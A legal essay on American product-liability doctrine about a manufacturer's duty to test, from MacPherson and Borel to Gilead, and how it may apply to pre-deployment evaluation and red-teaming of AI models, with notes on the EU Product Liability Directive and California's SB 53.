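# The manufacturer's duty to test and the pre-deployment testing of AI models

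## What a manufacturer must test for before sale

Under American law, a manufacturer owes reasonable care to the people its product may injure, which includes testing the product before sale. Courts usually consider this duty after someone has been hurt, for example when a wheel has collapsed or a medical device has damaged a joint. An expert testifies that some test would have revealed the danger, and the manufacturer replies that it never ran the test and didn't know about the danger. The court then has to decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have run the test. Judges developed their answers in cases about cars, asbestos and medical devices. Lawyers now ask the same question about AI developers, who largely choose for themselves how to test a model before release.

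Developers have two main names for that work. Pre-deployment evaluation means measuring an AI model's abilities and behaviour before its release, for instance by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions. Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults. Lawyers still dispute whether a model is a "product", but the duty to test developed in cases about products, so this section starts with those cases.

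### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards people one foreseeably puts at risk. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person in its position would have done, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury brought real damage. A missing test is evidence of breach but does not prove the other elements. Most courts hear a complaint about missing tests only as part of a claim about a defect. Bexis, a defence lawyer, lists many decisions that show this on the Drug and Device Law blog.

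A defect is a fault in a product's design, manufacture or warnings that makes it unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, such as a wheel made of bad wood. A design defect is present in every unit. California courts identify design defects in two ways, which Justice Edward Panelli (1991) summarised in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*: they ask whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they needed to know of. The kind of defect affects which tests matter. Inspecting items as they leave the factory will catch a bad wheel but not a hazard that every unit shares, which somebody has to find by studying the product in use.

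Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless. The California Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1963 so that the companies that sell defective products would bear the cost of injuries, rather than injured people who cannot protect themselves. The jury considers the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. A manufacturer can therefore lose despite an excellent testing programme, or win without having tested at all if its product was not defective.

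A manufacturer cannot warn of a danger it does not know about. In most states, it is therefore strictly liable for a missing warning only if it knew of the risk or could have known. This makes the manufacturer's research and testing relevant to the claim, even though strict liability is not supposed to depend on them.

### The wheel in MacPherson

Until the early twentieth century, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to those who bought from it directly, with an exception for poisons, explosives and similar things. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer. He was thrown out when the car, moving at eight miles an hour, collapsed because the spokes of one wheel were made of defective wood and crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and had not inspected it, although there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

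Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) held for New York's highest court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* that Buick owed a duty to MacPherson. He reasoned that a manufacturer must take care if its product will probably endanger life when badly made and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. Buick's car could go fifty miles an hour, and Buick knew that others would use it because it had seats for three and the buyer was a dealer who meant to resell it. Cardozo concluded that Buick was not free to sell the finished car without putting its parts through "ordinary and simple tests".

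The dissent, which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints with the majority opinion, contains the best fact for the defence. The supplier was a reputable firm that had already sent Buick 80,000 wheels, and none had been found to contain defective wood before this accident. Cardozo did not discuss the figure. He answered that Buick was responsible for the finished product, and that the amount of inspection must vary with the thing inspected: "The more probable the danger, the greater the need of caution." So a supplier's clean record does not replace a cheap check like this one on a part that can kill someone. Everybody knew what the check was for, though, and nobody asked Buick to do research.

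The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later included the principle in its Restatement (Second) of Torts, a non-binding summary of the common law that courts often follow. Under section 395, a manufacturer is liable if it fails to use reasonable care in making a product that it should recognise would be unreasonably risky if made carelessly. It is liable to people who use the product in a way it should expect, and to others whom that use will probably endanger. Under the section's official comments, reasonable care includes inspections and tests, both during manufacture and on the finished article. Trial judges described the duty to juries in similar terms. In *Lartigue v. R J Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1963), a suit over cigarettes, the judge told the jurors that a manufacturer must use reasonable care in testing its finished product to determine whether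 it is reasonably safe for its intended use.

### Borel and the manufacturer as expert

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. The insulation contained asbestos, and he described blowing the dust out of his nostrils by handfuls at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other men believed it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 a biopsy showed asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease. A year later surgeons removed his right lung, and doctors found mesothelioma, a cancer. He had sued eleven manufacturers but died before the trial, and his widow took over the suit. Six of the manufacturers were still defendants at the end.

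Their main defence was that no one could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge John Minor Wisdom (1973) of the federal appeals court that covers Texas cited medical evidence against this defence. An English doctor had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924. Reports of the disease in insulation workers appeared by 1934, and an expert testified to "dozens and dozens" of articles before 1935. In 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories, and in 1947 an association of government hygienists proposed a limit on dust in the air. By 1965 researchers had examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union. They found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and lung abnormalities in over ninety per cent of those with more than forty years in the trade.

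The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But asbestosis usually takes between ten and twenty-five years or more to appear, and 95 per cent of the men surveyed had worked at the trade for less than ten years, so the survey came too early for the disease to have appeared in most of them. The survey also cautioned that it gave no full picture of what a worker breathes in over the years.

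None of the defendants had ever tested how its products affected the workers who installed them, measured whether the workers' exposure exceeded the hygienists' limit, or checked whether that limit was adequate. Wisdom held them to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". An expert must at least keep up with the science, and a court presumes that the manufacturer knows what has been published. "Even more importantly", he wrote, a manufacturer has a duty to test and inspect its product, and the research "must be commensurate with the dangers involved". A manufacturer may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". He added that each manufacturer bears the burden of showing that its conduct was proportionate to its duty. In negligence the plaintiff normally has to prove the breach, and Wisdom did not explain how the two rules fit together.

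The manufacturers also complained that the trial judge had implied an independent duty to test. Wisdom replied that the duty was well established. The jury found four of the six companies negligent, but it also found Borel negligent, which at the time defeated a negligence claim in Texas. His widow instead recovered in strict liability for the failure to warn, and the court awarded her $58,534.04 after deducting the earlier settlements. The duty to test supported the strict liability claim because it was one reason the jury could find the danger foreseeable.

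It is unclear how much the duty to test affected the outcome in *Borel*. A company that ran no tests but read the medical journals would have learned of asbestosis in the 1930s. Judge Wisdom's language about testing therefore goes further than the facts required, and a later defendant can fairly argue that *Borel* was a case about ignoring published science.

### Constructive knowledge

Still, under the reasoning in *Borel*, a manufacturer gains nothing by refusing to look for dangers. To win a claim over a missing warning, the plaintiff has to show that the manufacturer knew of the danger or should have known. A company that never tested can truthfully deny that it knew, so the court asks what it should have known. The court holds the company to the standard of an expert in its position, who would have read the research and run tests in proportion to the danger. It treats the company as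 knowing whatever that reading and testing would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, and the duty to warn applies as if the company had actually known.

The argument fails if reasonable research would have found nothing, and *Anderson* concerned that limit. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, sued asbestos manufacturers in strict liability. The California Supreme Court had to decide whether the manufacturers could present evidence that the science of the day could not have revealed the risk. Anderson argued that such evidence would improperly bring negligence into a strict liability case. Panelli and the majority allowed the evidence, because a manufacturer is liable for a missing warning only if the risk was known or knowable when it made or distributed the product. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" he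 asked. Without that limit, a manufacturer would become the insurer of everyone who used its product. In an earlier case about prescription drugs, the court had also worried that companies would stop developing new products for fear of what later science might find.

Panelli's standard holds a manufacturer to the best scientific and medical knowledge generally recognised at the time, whatever the company itself believed. If a manufacturer's own tests show no danger but other scientists report one, the company might escape liability in negligence, since a reasonable maker could trust its own results, but under strict liability it would still have to warn. Justice Mosk, who wrote separately, doubted that the distinction makes much difference in practice, because under either theory the plaintiff must show actual or constructive knowledge. Justice Broussard pointed out that the ruling covers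 only warnings. He thought that if a plaintiff argues solely that a design was less safe than consumers expect, it may not matter whether anyone could have known of the risk.

"Knowable" could still mean either what scientists had already established or what they would have found if someone had run an experiment that was feasible at the time. Asbestos makers lost on either reading, but the two readings give opposite results for a product that nobody has studied.

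### Risks that nobody suspected

Andrew Rodriguez had shoulder surgery in November 2004. For two days afterwards, a pump made by Stryker fed a local anaesthetic, bupivacaine, into the joint. In 2008 he learned that he had no cartilage left in the shoulder, a condition called chondrolysis. The first case linking chondrolysis to anaesthetics was published in 2005. Rodriguez argued that Stryker should have known of the risk anyway, and should have studied the effects of using its pump in a joint.

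Rodriguez offered thirteen articles from the seventy years before his operation. Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2012), in *Rodriguez v. Stryker Corp*, reviewed all of them for the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. One described weeks of injections into rabbits' joints. Three compared rinsing fluids for surgery, and four attributed chondrolysis to a dye or an antiseptic. Three studied the anaesthetic bupivacaine in joints but reported temporary effects or none. Another listed a pain pump among several possible factors in one unexplained case, and the last warned about repeated injections, which a pump avoids. To conclude from these articles that an anaesthetic could cause permanent damage, a jury would have to assume that different fluids do the same harm and that temporary harm becomes permanent, which Sutton called "hindsight negligence".

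The trial judge had held that Tennessee law recognises no general duty to test (McConnell, 2011). Sutton did not go that far. He wrote that a manufacturer must use ordinary and reasonable care in testing for potential danger, but has no duty to look for a hidden danger if neither the company nor the medical profession had "a reasonable basis to suspect" it.

This is hard to reconcile with *Borel*. Suspicion often comes from a test. If each company may wait until its field suspects a danger, and no one in the field has run the study, the first evidence will come from injured patients. Wisdom's remark about the hue and cry seems aimed at this problem. But Sutton was right to worry that no company can test for everything, and that the one missing study will always look obvious to a jury that already knows how the patient was hurt.

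MacPherson v. Buick suggests a partial answer. Buick had no particular reason to suspect its wheels, but Cardozo still required a simple test because anyone could see what would happen if a wheel failed at speed. On that view, a product's obvious capacity for harm is enough reason to require basic tests. Before requiring long and costly research, a court can fairly ask for some evidence pointing to a particular risk.

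How strong the sign must be depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. Later in 2012 another panel of Sutton's court heard the case of a seventeen-year-old who also developed chondrolysis, after her surgeon placed a Breg pain pump in her shoulder joint in March 2005. In *Krumpelbeck v. Breg, Inc*, Judge Bernice Donald (2012) agreed that the literature gave no notice of chondrolysis specifically. But earlier studies had linked infusing chemicals into joints with cartilage damage, and a jury could find that this was enough for a reasonable manufacturer to see the need for testing. The Food and Drug Administration had also refused four times between 1998 and 2004 to clear Breg's pumps for such uses, because Breg had no data showing they were safe. Donald accepted that the refusals were not evidence of danger, but Breg might still have learned from them that it needed to run tests,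 especially as there was evidence that it promoted those uses anyway.

The decision is unpublished, so it carries little weight as precedent, and it applied an Ohio statute where Sutton had applied Tennessee law. The evidence of promotion was also stronger. Still, much of the difference between the two results arises because Donald asked about harm to cartilage, while Sutton asked about one disease. A court deciding what an AI developer had reason to suspect will face the same choice. A new model has no scientific literature of its own before release, when only the developer and the testers it admits can study it. But research on earlier models may already have described the general kind of harm, and under Donald's approach that could be enough to require a test.

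## When a missing test leads to liability

Most American courts consider a failure-to-test claim only as part of a claim that the product was defective. A plaintiff who loses the defect claim therefore also loses the testing claim, however careless the testing was.

### Why courts refuse a separate claim

The reasoning that courts cite most often comes from *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co* (1989), a suit over an intrauterine contraceptive device. The jury found that Searle had designed and manufactured the device with reasonable care, but had negligently failed to warn about it and to test it. Searle asked Judge Renner to set aside the finding on testing. He did so, and acknowledged that he had created the separate claim himself by asking the jury a separate question about testing.

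Renner concluded that a breach of the duty to test "cannot by itself cause any injury". The argument starts from the purpose of testing, which is to discover defects and dangers. A manufacturer that discovers a danger should either change the product or warn people about the danger. If it does neither, it sells a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or warning, and the injured person can sue over that defect. If it designs and makes the product safely and gives an adequate warning, the user is no worse off for the missing test.

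This argument is hard to fault on causation, since a company that sells a sound ladder without testing it has hurt nobody. It is weaker when "adequate warning" has its legal meaning. A warning usually has to cover only knowable dangers, so a product can have no legal defect and still injure people in a way that nobody had discovered. Someone injured this way could fairly say that the missing test hurt her, because it was the reason nobody knew about the danger.

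### Valentine's two trials

A California plaintiff made that argument in the 1990s. California law on this point matters because OpenAI and several other large AI developers are headquartered in the state.

Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in January 1975, and doctors diagnosed her with lupus, an autoimmune disease, around 1976. In 1992 she and her husband sued Baxter and others over the implants, which Heyer-Schulte had made. Heyer-Schulte had checked each batch of raw silicone, paid outside contractors to test for acute toxicity, and destroyed sample implants from every lot to make sure the gel had cured. The couple argued that it should also have tested for long-term effects.

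The first jury rejected the claims for strict liability and fraud. It found Baxter negligent in some respect but could not agree on whether the negligence had caused the illness. The second jury cleared Baxter of negligent design and manufacture but after seven days was deadlocked over the warning. At the request of Valentine's lawyers, the judge then added a question about testing. Nine of the twelve jurors found that Baxter had been negligent in testing or inspecting the implants, but only eight found that this had caused Valentine's injury, one short of the nine needed for a civil verdict in California. The judge declared a mistrial and later entered judgment for Baxter.

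In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, Justice Reardon (1999), writing for the California Court of Appeal, upheld the judgment and called the finding on testing "legally superfluous", so a ninth vote would not have saved the claim. The second jury had rejected the claims about design and manufacture. The first had rejected strict liability for failure to warn, and Reardon reasoned that this also defeated the claim of negligent failure to warn, because strict liability requires a manufacturer to warn of a wider set of risks. He quoted Renner at length and concluded that "nothing remains upon which to hang the testing and inspection duties".

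Valentine's lawyers replied that long-term tests would have produced knowledge the scientific community lacked, since some dangers appear only with time. Reardon answered that Baxter had a continuing duty to warn as the science developed, and that without the subsumption rule its liability would depend on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done". The first answer doesn't address the lawyers' argument, because a duty to pass on what scientists know doesn't help when nobody has done the study. The second is better, but it is an objection to guesswork, so it wouldn't apply to a plaintiff who could prove what the test would have shown.

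Valentine would have struggled to prove it. By her second trial, researchers had completed more than thirty controlled epidemiological studies, and none had found a statistically significant risk of systemic disease in women with implants. Experts also testified that she had symptoms of lupus before the operation. Under Reardon's language, even a plaintiff with strong evidence about the missing test would lose, but Valentine did not have such evidence.

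### Pennsylvania, and the list of 151 decisions

Pennsylvania law once looked more favourable to plaintiffs. Clifton Hoffman took Aralen, a brand of the malaria drug chloroquine, from 1957 to 1965 for a form of lupus that affects the skin. Damage to his retinas left him legally blind, and a jury awarded him $437,000. In *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug, Inc*, a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law held that the trial judge had been right to let the jury consider whether the company had tested the drug adequately (Biggs, 1973). Hoffman had also sued over the lack of a warning, so the court did not have to decide whether a claim about testing could succeed by itself.

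Pennsylvania's own courts later rejected failure to test as a separate claim. Bexis quotes the ruling of the state's Superior Court, an intermediate appeal court, in *Viguers v. Philip Morris* (2003) that negligent failure to test "is not a viable cause of action". In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2010), a suit over a diet drug, the plaintiff relied on *Hoffman*, but the Superior Court said that the federal decision did not bind it and that any duty to test belonged inside her claims for defective design or failure to warn. By the time the state supreme court ruled in 2014, she had dropped the separate claim and conceded that testing was "part and parcel" of her claim for negligent marketing.

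The Drug and Device Law blog lists 151 decisions of this kind, the latest from September 2025. Bexis, who compiled the list, defends manufacturers and includes only decisions that rejected a separate duty to test, so the list cannot show how often courts disagree. Many entries are decisions in which trial judges repeat one state's settled rule, often that of Florida or Pennsylvania.

Still, the five decisions that Bexis cites for the other side in an earlier post are old, dating from 1969 to 1984. In these decisions, which include *Hoffman*, judges used what Bexis calls "loose language" about testing duties. According to Bexis, all five arose within ordinary defect claims. So did *Borel*, which the widow won because of the missing warning.

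### Testing records as evidence of a defect

The jury can usually still hear about the missing test. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), another breast implant case, the highest court of Massachusetts held that evidence of inadequate testing is relevant to claims about design, manufacturing or warning defects. In *Green v. General Motors* (1998), a New Jersey appeal court wrote that such evidence may help to explain why a design was defective. Both courts held that testing is not a separate basis for liability, but they considered the mistake at trial harmless and let the plaintiffs keep their verdicts, as Bexis records. Much the same rule about testing applied in Valentine's suit against Baxter over the same kind of product, but Valentine, unlike Vassallo, did not win on claims about the product and its warnings, and Baxter prevailed.

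Bringing negligent testing as a separate claim has hurt other plaintiffs. In *Mercer v. Pittway* (2000), a smoke detector case, the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury consider negligent testing as its own claim. South Carolina's supreme court did the same in *Branham v. Ford* (2010). A careful lawyer will therefore omit the separate claim and use the testing records to support the design and warning claims.

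Trial judges decide whether and for what purposes plaintiffs can use those records. In 2013 a federal judge applying Georgia law to surgical mesh ruled that a failure to test before sale might be relevant to design, warnings and punitive damages. But the plaintiffs could not use it to argue for warnings about dangers beyond the state of the art when the mesh was sold. Ten years later a federal judge in Georgia granted a motion to exclude testing evidence from another mesh case.

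### From the missing test to the injury

In a defect claim, a plaintiff who relies on a missing test must prove that a reasonable manufacturer would have run the test, that the test would have revealed the danger, that the manufacturer would then have changed the product or its warning, and that the change would have prevented the injury.

It is hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a California case about an oral contraceptive, the plaintiff tried to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer because it had not done certain clinical studies. The Court of Appeal refused to presume that the studies would have established a link between the drug and her injury, and she lost without a jury verdict. In *Lindquist v. Ayerst Laboratories* (1980), about an anaesthetic, the Kansas Supreme Court held that a plaintiff fails if he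 cannot show that more tests would have produced more conclusive results. Those results had to be strong enough to justify a different warning.

Hoffman's lawyers began with what the company had tested. Of its fifteen or so animal studies, only three lasted longer than a year. One used rats, but the researchers made no special examination of the retina. Another used monkeys, but it evaluated Aralen together with aspirin, and Hoffman's expert said that it revealed nothing about Aralen alone. The company did not run the third, on cats, until 1968, after Hoffman had stopped taking the drug. The lawyers then called Dr Carr, a scientist who had caused retinal degeneration in rats by feeding them chloroquine in 1964 and 1965. He testified that such a study had been technologically feasible ten years earlier. Biggs held that a jury could decide from this evidence both whether the company's tests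 were adequate and whether better ones would have revealed the harm.

The company argued that it could not have been negligent in failing to look for a link that nobody suspected. Biggs rejected the argument. Doctors had been writing to the company since 1956 about patients with damaged eyesight, and he thought it at least open to question whether the company had used the foresight its business required. Judge Hastie, who wrote separately, would have upheld the whole verdict because of evidence that the company sold the drug before it had finished investigating the side effects.

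A jury could also reasonably infer that the company would have warned physicians sooner if it had known about the permanent damage sooner. Once reports of the damage had accumulated, it put a warning in its 1962 product literature, and in February 1963 it sent letters to 248,000 physicians.

It was less certain that an earlier warning would have saved Hoffman's sight. His dermatologist, Dr Cohen, already knew that long use of the drug could harm the eyes and had told Hoffman so. But Cohen testified that he had not known the damage would be irreversible, and a doctor might well stop prescribing a skin treatment after learning that. Manufacturers often win on this question. According to Bexis, they usually defend themselves by proving that the label already covered the risk, or that the prescribing doctor knew of it anyway and never read the label.

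Proving what a missing test would have found may be easier with an AI model than with a drug. If the developer has kept the model, an expert can run the test years later, as Carr did with his rats, though the model's answers may vary between runs. It will probably be harder to show that a different model or a clearer warning would have changed what happened to the user.

### Gilead and negligence without a defect

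For two years it seemed that California plaintiffs might not need to prove a defect. Gilead sold an HIV drug called TDF, which could damage the kidneys, bones and teeth. It had also invented a related drug, TAF, that patients could take in a much lower dose. In a fourteen-day trial, it gave TAF to twenty people and TDF to ten. It stopped work on TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. Thousands of patients sued, alleging that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back to protect its profits, which Gilead denied. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, but in 2024 the California Court of Appeal, in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, let their negligence claim go ahead.

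The California Supreme Court reversed that decision on 3 August 2026. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) wrote that the court had "substantial doubt" that manufacturers owe any such duty apart from their duty to sell products free of defects. The court left that question open and held only that, even if a broader duty exists, it does not cover a drug company's decision about whether and when to bring a possibly safer drug to market.

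Much of Groban's reasoning concerned tests that Gilead had not yet run. The patients would have been better off only if TAF had succeeded in large clinical trials, the Food and Drug Administration had approved it, and their doctors had chosen it. Fewer than one in eight medicines that enter clinical trials win approval. The duty would in effect have forced Gilead to run those trials, and the company had estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million. Groban also feared that companies would avoid early studies if plaintiffs could later use the results against them.

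An AI developer might avoid an evaluation for the same reason. But in a claim about a missing warning, the rule on constructive knowledge would remove most of the benefit of avoiding it.

Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have settled the open question by holding that a negligence claim over a product always requires a defect. Justice Evans, the only dissenter, pointed out that juries already judge complicated scientific decisions in hindsight whenever they decide whether a drug is defective. That is a fair reply to the worry about hindsight, but it does less to answer the causation problem, because a jury would have had to guess the results of trials that Gilead had not run, much as in *Valentine*.

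Groban stressed that plaintiffs can still bring ordinary claims about defective products. But a Californian who concedes that an AI model was not defective, and complains only that the developer tested it carelessly, must now overcome both *Valentine* and the supreme court's doubts. The defect requirement, though, comes from cases about manufacturers and their products, while California's Civil Code imposes a general duty of reasonable care on everyone. A developer that persuades a court that its model is not a product may therefore find it harder to insist on proof of a defect.

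### The European directive

European Union law still requires a defect for liability, but a new directive makes defects easier to prove. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It defines software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability does not depend on fault, so a claimant need not prove that a careful developer would have run a particular test.

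The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its testing records. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

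A company can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a developer cannot rely on its own tests having found nothing.

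## How much testing of an AI model is enough

American courts have only begun to hear injury suits over general-purpose AI models, so a judge deciding whether a developer tested enough will find little precedent about AI. But older cases about ordinary products already give lawyers an argument that poor evaluation can make a developer liable.

### Why evaluation is already a liability matter

A developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its work foreseeably endangers. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), this duty does not come from a contract, so a developer can owe it to strangers as well as to users. The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage, but narrow for emotional distress and financial loss. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a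 carelessly developed AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, who has no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine.

Developers learn of most dangers in a model by testing it. They choose its training data and methods, but an automated process of trial and error sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ramakrishnan describes the weights as discovered rather than designed. A developer can write careful instructions for a model and still release it with a harmful tendency that the instructions do not cover, unless somebody finds it by testing.

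Under the constructive knowledge rule from *Borel*, a developer also cannot plead ignorance of a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) adds that a developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a commonly used technique. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

The argument is sound, but it proves only that a developer must test reasonably. An injured person still has to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury, and a court may also ask whether the developer had any reason to suspect the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals could misuse it, and a criminal who then uses the model to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. They think the company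 could plausibly be liable, but a court might call the crime unforeseeable, or refuse on policy grounds to hold the company responsible, as some courts have done in cases against gun manufacturers.

### Cost against risk

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge, the *Anna C*, should bear part of the loss because the barge's attendant was away. The barge had broken loose with others in New York Harbor in January 1944, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had gone ashore the evening before, nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

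Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand did not put figures on these. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent.

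For a test, the probability has several parts, because testing prevents harm only if the model has a fault, the test finds it and the developer can fix it. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a serious fault, a 60 per cent chance that a certain test would find the fault, and a 50 per cent chance that a fix would then work. If the fault would otherwise cause $200 million of harm, the value of the test is:

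0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 × $200 million = $6 million

If the test costs $2 million, a reasonable developer runs it. But if the chance of a fault is only 1 per cent, the test is worth $0.6 million, and by this measure the developer may skip it. The test becomes worth its cost when the chance of a fault reaches about 3.3 per cent.

The burden of testing should include more than staff and computing time. The public also loses benefits when a useful model is delayed or when a fix makes it refuse harmless requests. Ramakrishnan sees it as an advantage of negligence that a court can consider such benefits, which strict liability tends to ignore. But a test is worth more than the simple calculation suggests, because one round of testing may cover many faults, and a developer that cannot fix a fault can still warn users or hold the model back.

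This yardstick explains why a developer must run a cheap test for a deadly fault but may skip an expensive test for an unlikely one. However, nobody has reliable figures to use in it. A harbour master can count how often barges break loose, but a new model may behave differently from every earlier one. The same model may write software, discuss symptoms and keep a lonely person company, and each use has its own dangers. Other companies may also retrain it for purposes the developer never tested. The chance that a test will find a fault is also uncertain, because it depends on how closely the test resembles actual use. One honest expert could put the chance of a fault at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and in the example that difference would decide the case.

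Jurors seldom see Hand's formula. Under a standard California negligence instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. One of the state's design-defect instructions is closer to Hand's comparison and more generous to plaintiffs, because once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under that instruction, jurors must also consider the feasibility and cost of a safer design, which Ramakrishnan argues will confuse them if the real complaint is that the developer tested too little.

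### What other developers do

If the probabilities are too uncertain, a court can look at custom, meaning what other firms in the industry usually do. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither crew heard it because the only radio receivers on board were the masters' own and did not work. The tugs' owner argued that the industry had not generally adopted receivers.

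In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) rejected that defence. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could not easily escape a storm.

Hand found no custom either way, although lawyers often cite the case as a condemnation of an entire industry. One shipping line had equipped its tugs with radios and the others had not. He concluded that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". He also had unusually good evidence of what a working radio would have changed. Other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a milder forecast that morning, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted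 that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening report. If one AI developer ran an evaluation and changed its model because of the result, a plaintiff could use that history in much the same way against a competitor that never ran the evaluation.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), expects custom to protect developers much better than this. He predicted that a court would be unlikely to hold OpenAI liable if it did all the standard red-teaming and evaluations before releasing GPT-5, and someone then tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam. He thought this would probably be true even if the engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because courts ask narrow questions about carelessness. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth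 the risk to others. Weil therefore wants strict liability for advanced AI, since the best practices now known may not be good enough.

Weil is probably right that a developer is unlikely to be found negligent for a fault that no known test would have caught. The plaintiff would then be objecting to the release of the model itself, and courts seldom treat that kind of decision as negligent. But omitting a particular test is more like speeding than like deciding to make the trip. If the test was cheap and a competitor was already running it, Hand's reasoning applies directly. Weil also seems too pessimistic about the case in which engineers knew that the safeguards would fail. Their knowledge raises the probability of harm in Hand's comparison, so the developer would have to consider stronger precautions.

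### A professional standard

Choi considers an alternative that gives custom more weight. Courts judge most people by what a reasonable person should do, but judge doctors and lawyers by the established customs of their profession. A practitioner who follows a minority school of thought is not careless, even if the majority strongly disagrees. Choi thinks this customary standard is arguably a better fit for AI, because practices change quickly and vary between companies and uses. Attempts to define "reasonable" software development have failed for similar reasons.

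He does not think it would protect every industry practice. Experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, which would make those customs more transparent, and a court could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so if all of them omit a useful test to save time, the omission becomes the custom. Hand's rule lets a court correct this, but under a professional standard the court would usually have to defer to the custom. The professional standard is also hard to reconcile with *Borel*, which tied the amount of research to the danger and not to what competitors did. A court that treats a model as a product has little reason to judge its developer by professional custom, as it would a doctor.

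The ordinary standard already leaves some room for disagreement. According to Choi, it would not require a developer to adopt cutting-edge research, especially research not yet established in practice. He also sees some reasons to expect agreement on methods, since commercial developers form a fairly small community and use similar techniques.

### Statutes and published standards

Courts can also look to legislatures and standards bodies for guidance. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. Breaking an industry safety standard is also strong evidence of negligence. Complying with a rule or standard helps the defendant but usually does not settle the matter.

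The AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that it could still carry legal weight, because courts measure negligence by reasonable practice. But Choi points out that the framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A plaintiff could cite it against a developer that hardly tested at all, but it would be much less useful for proving that a developer should have run a particular test.

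California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The statute does not prescribe particular tests, but the legislature wrote in its findings that public safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, which is close to the rule in *Borel*.

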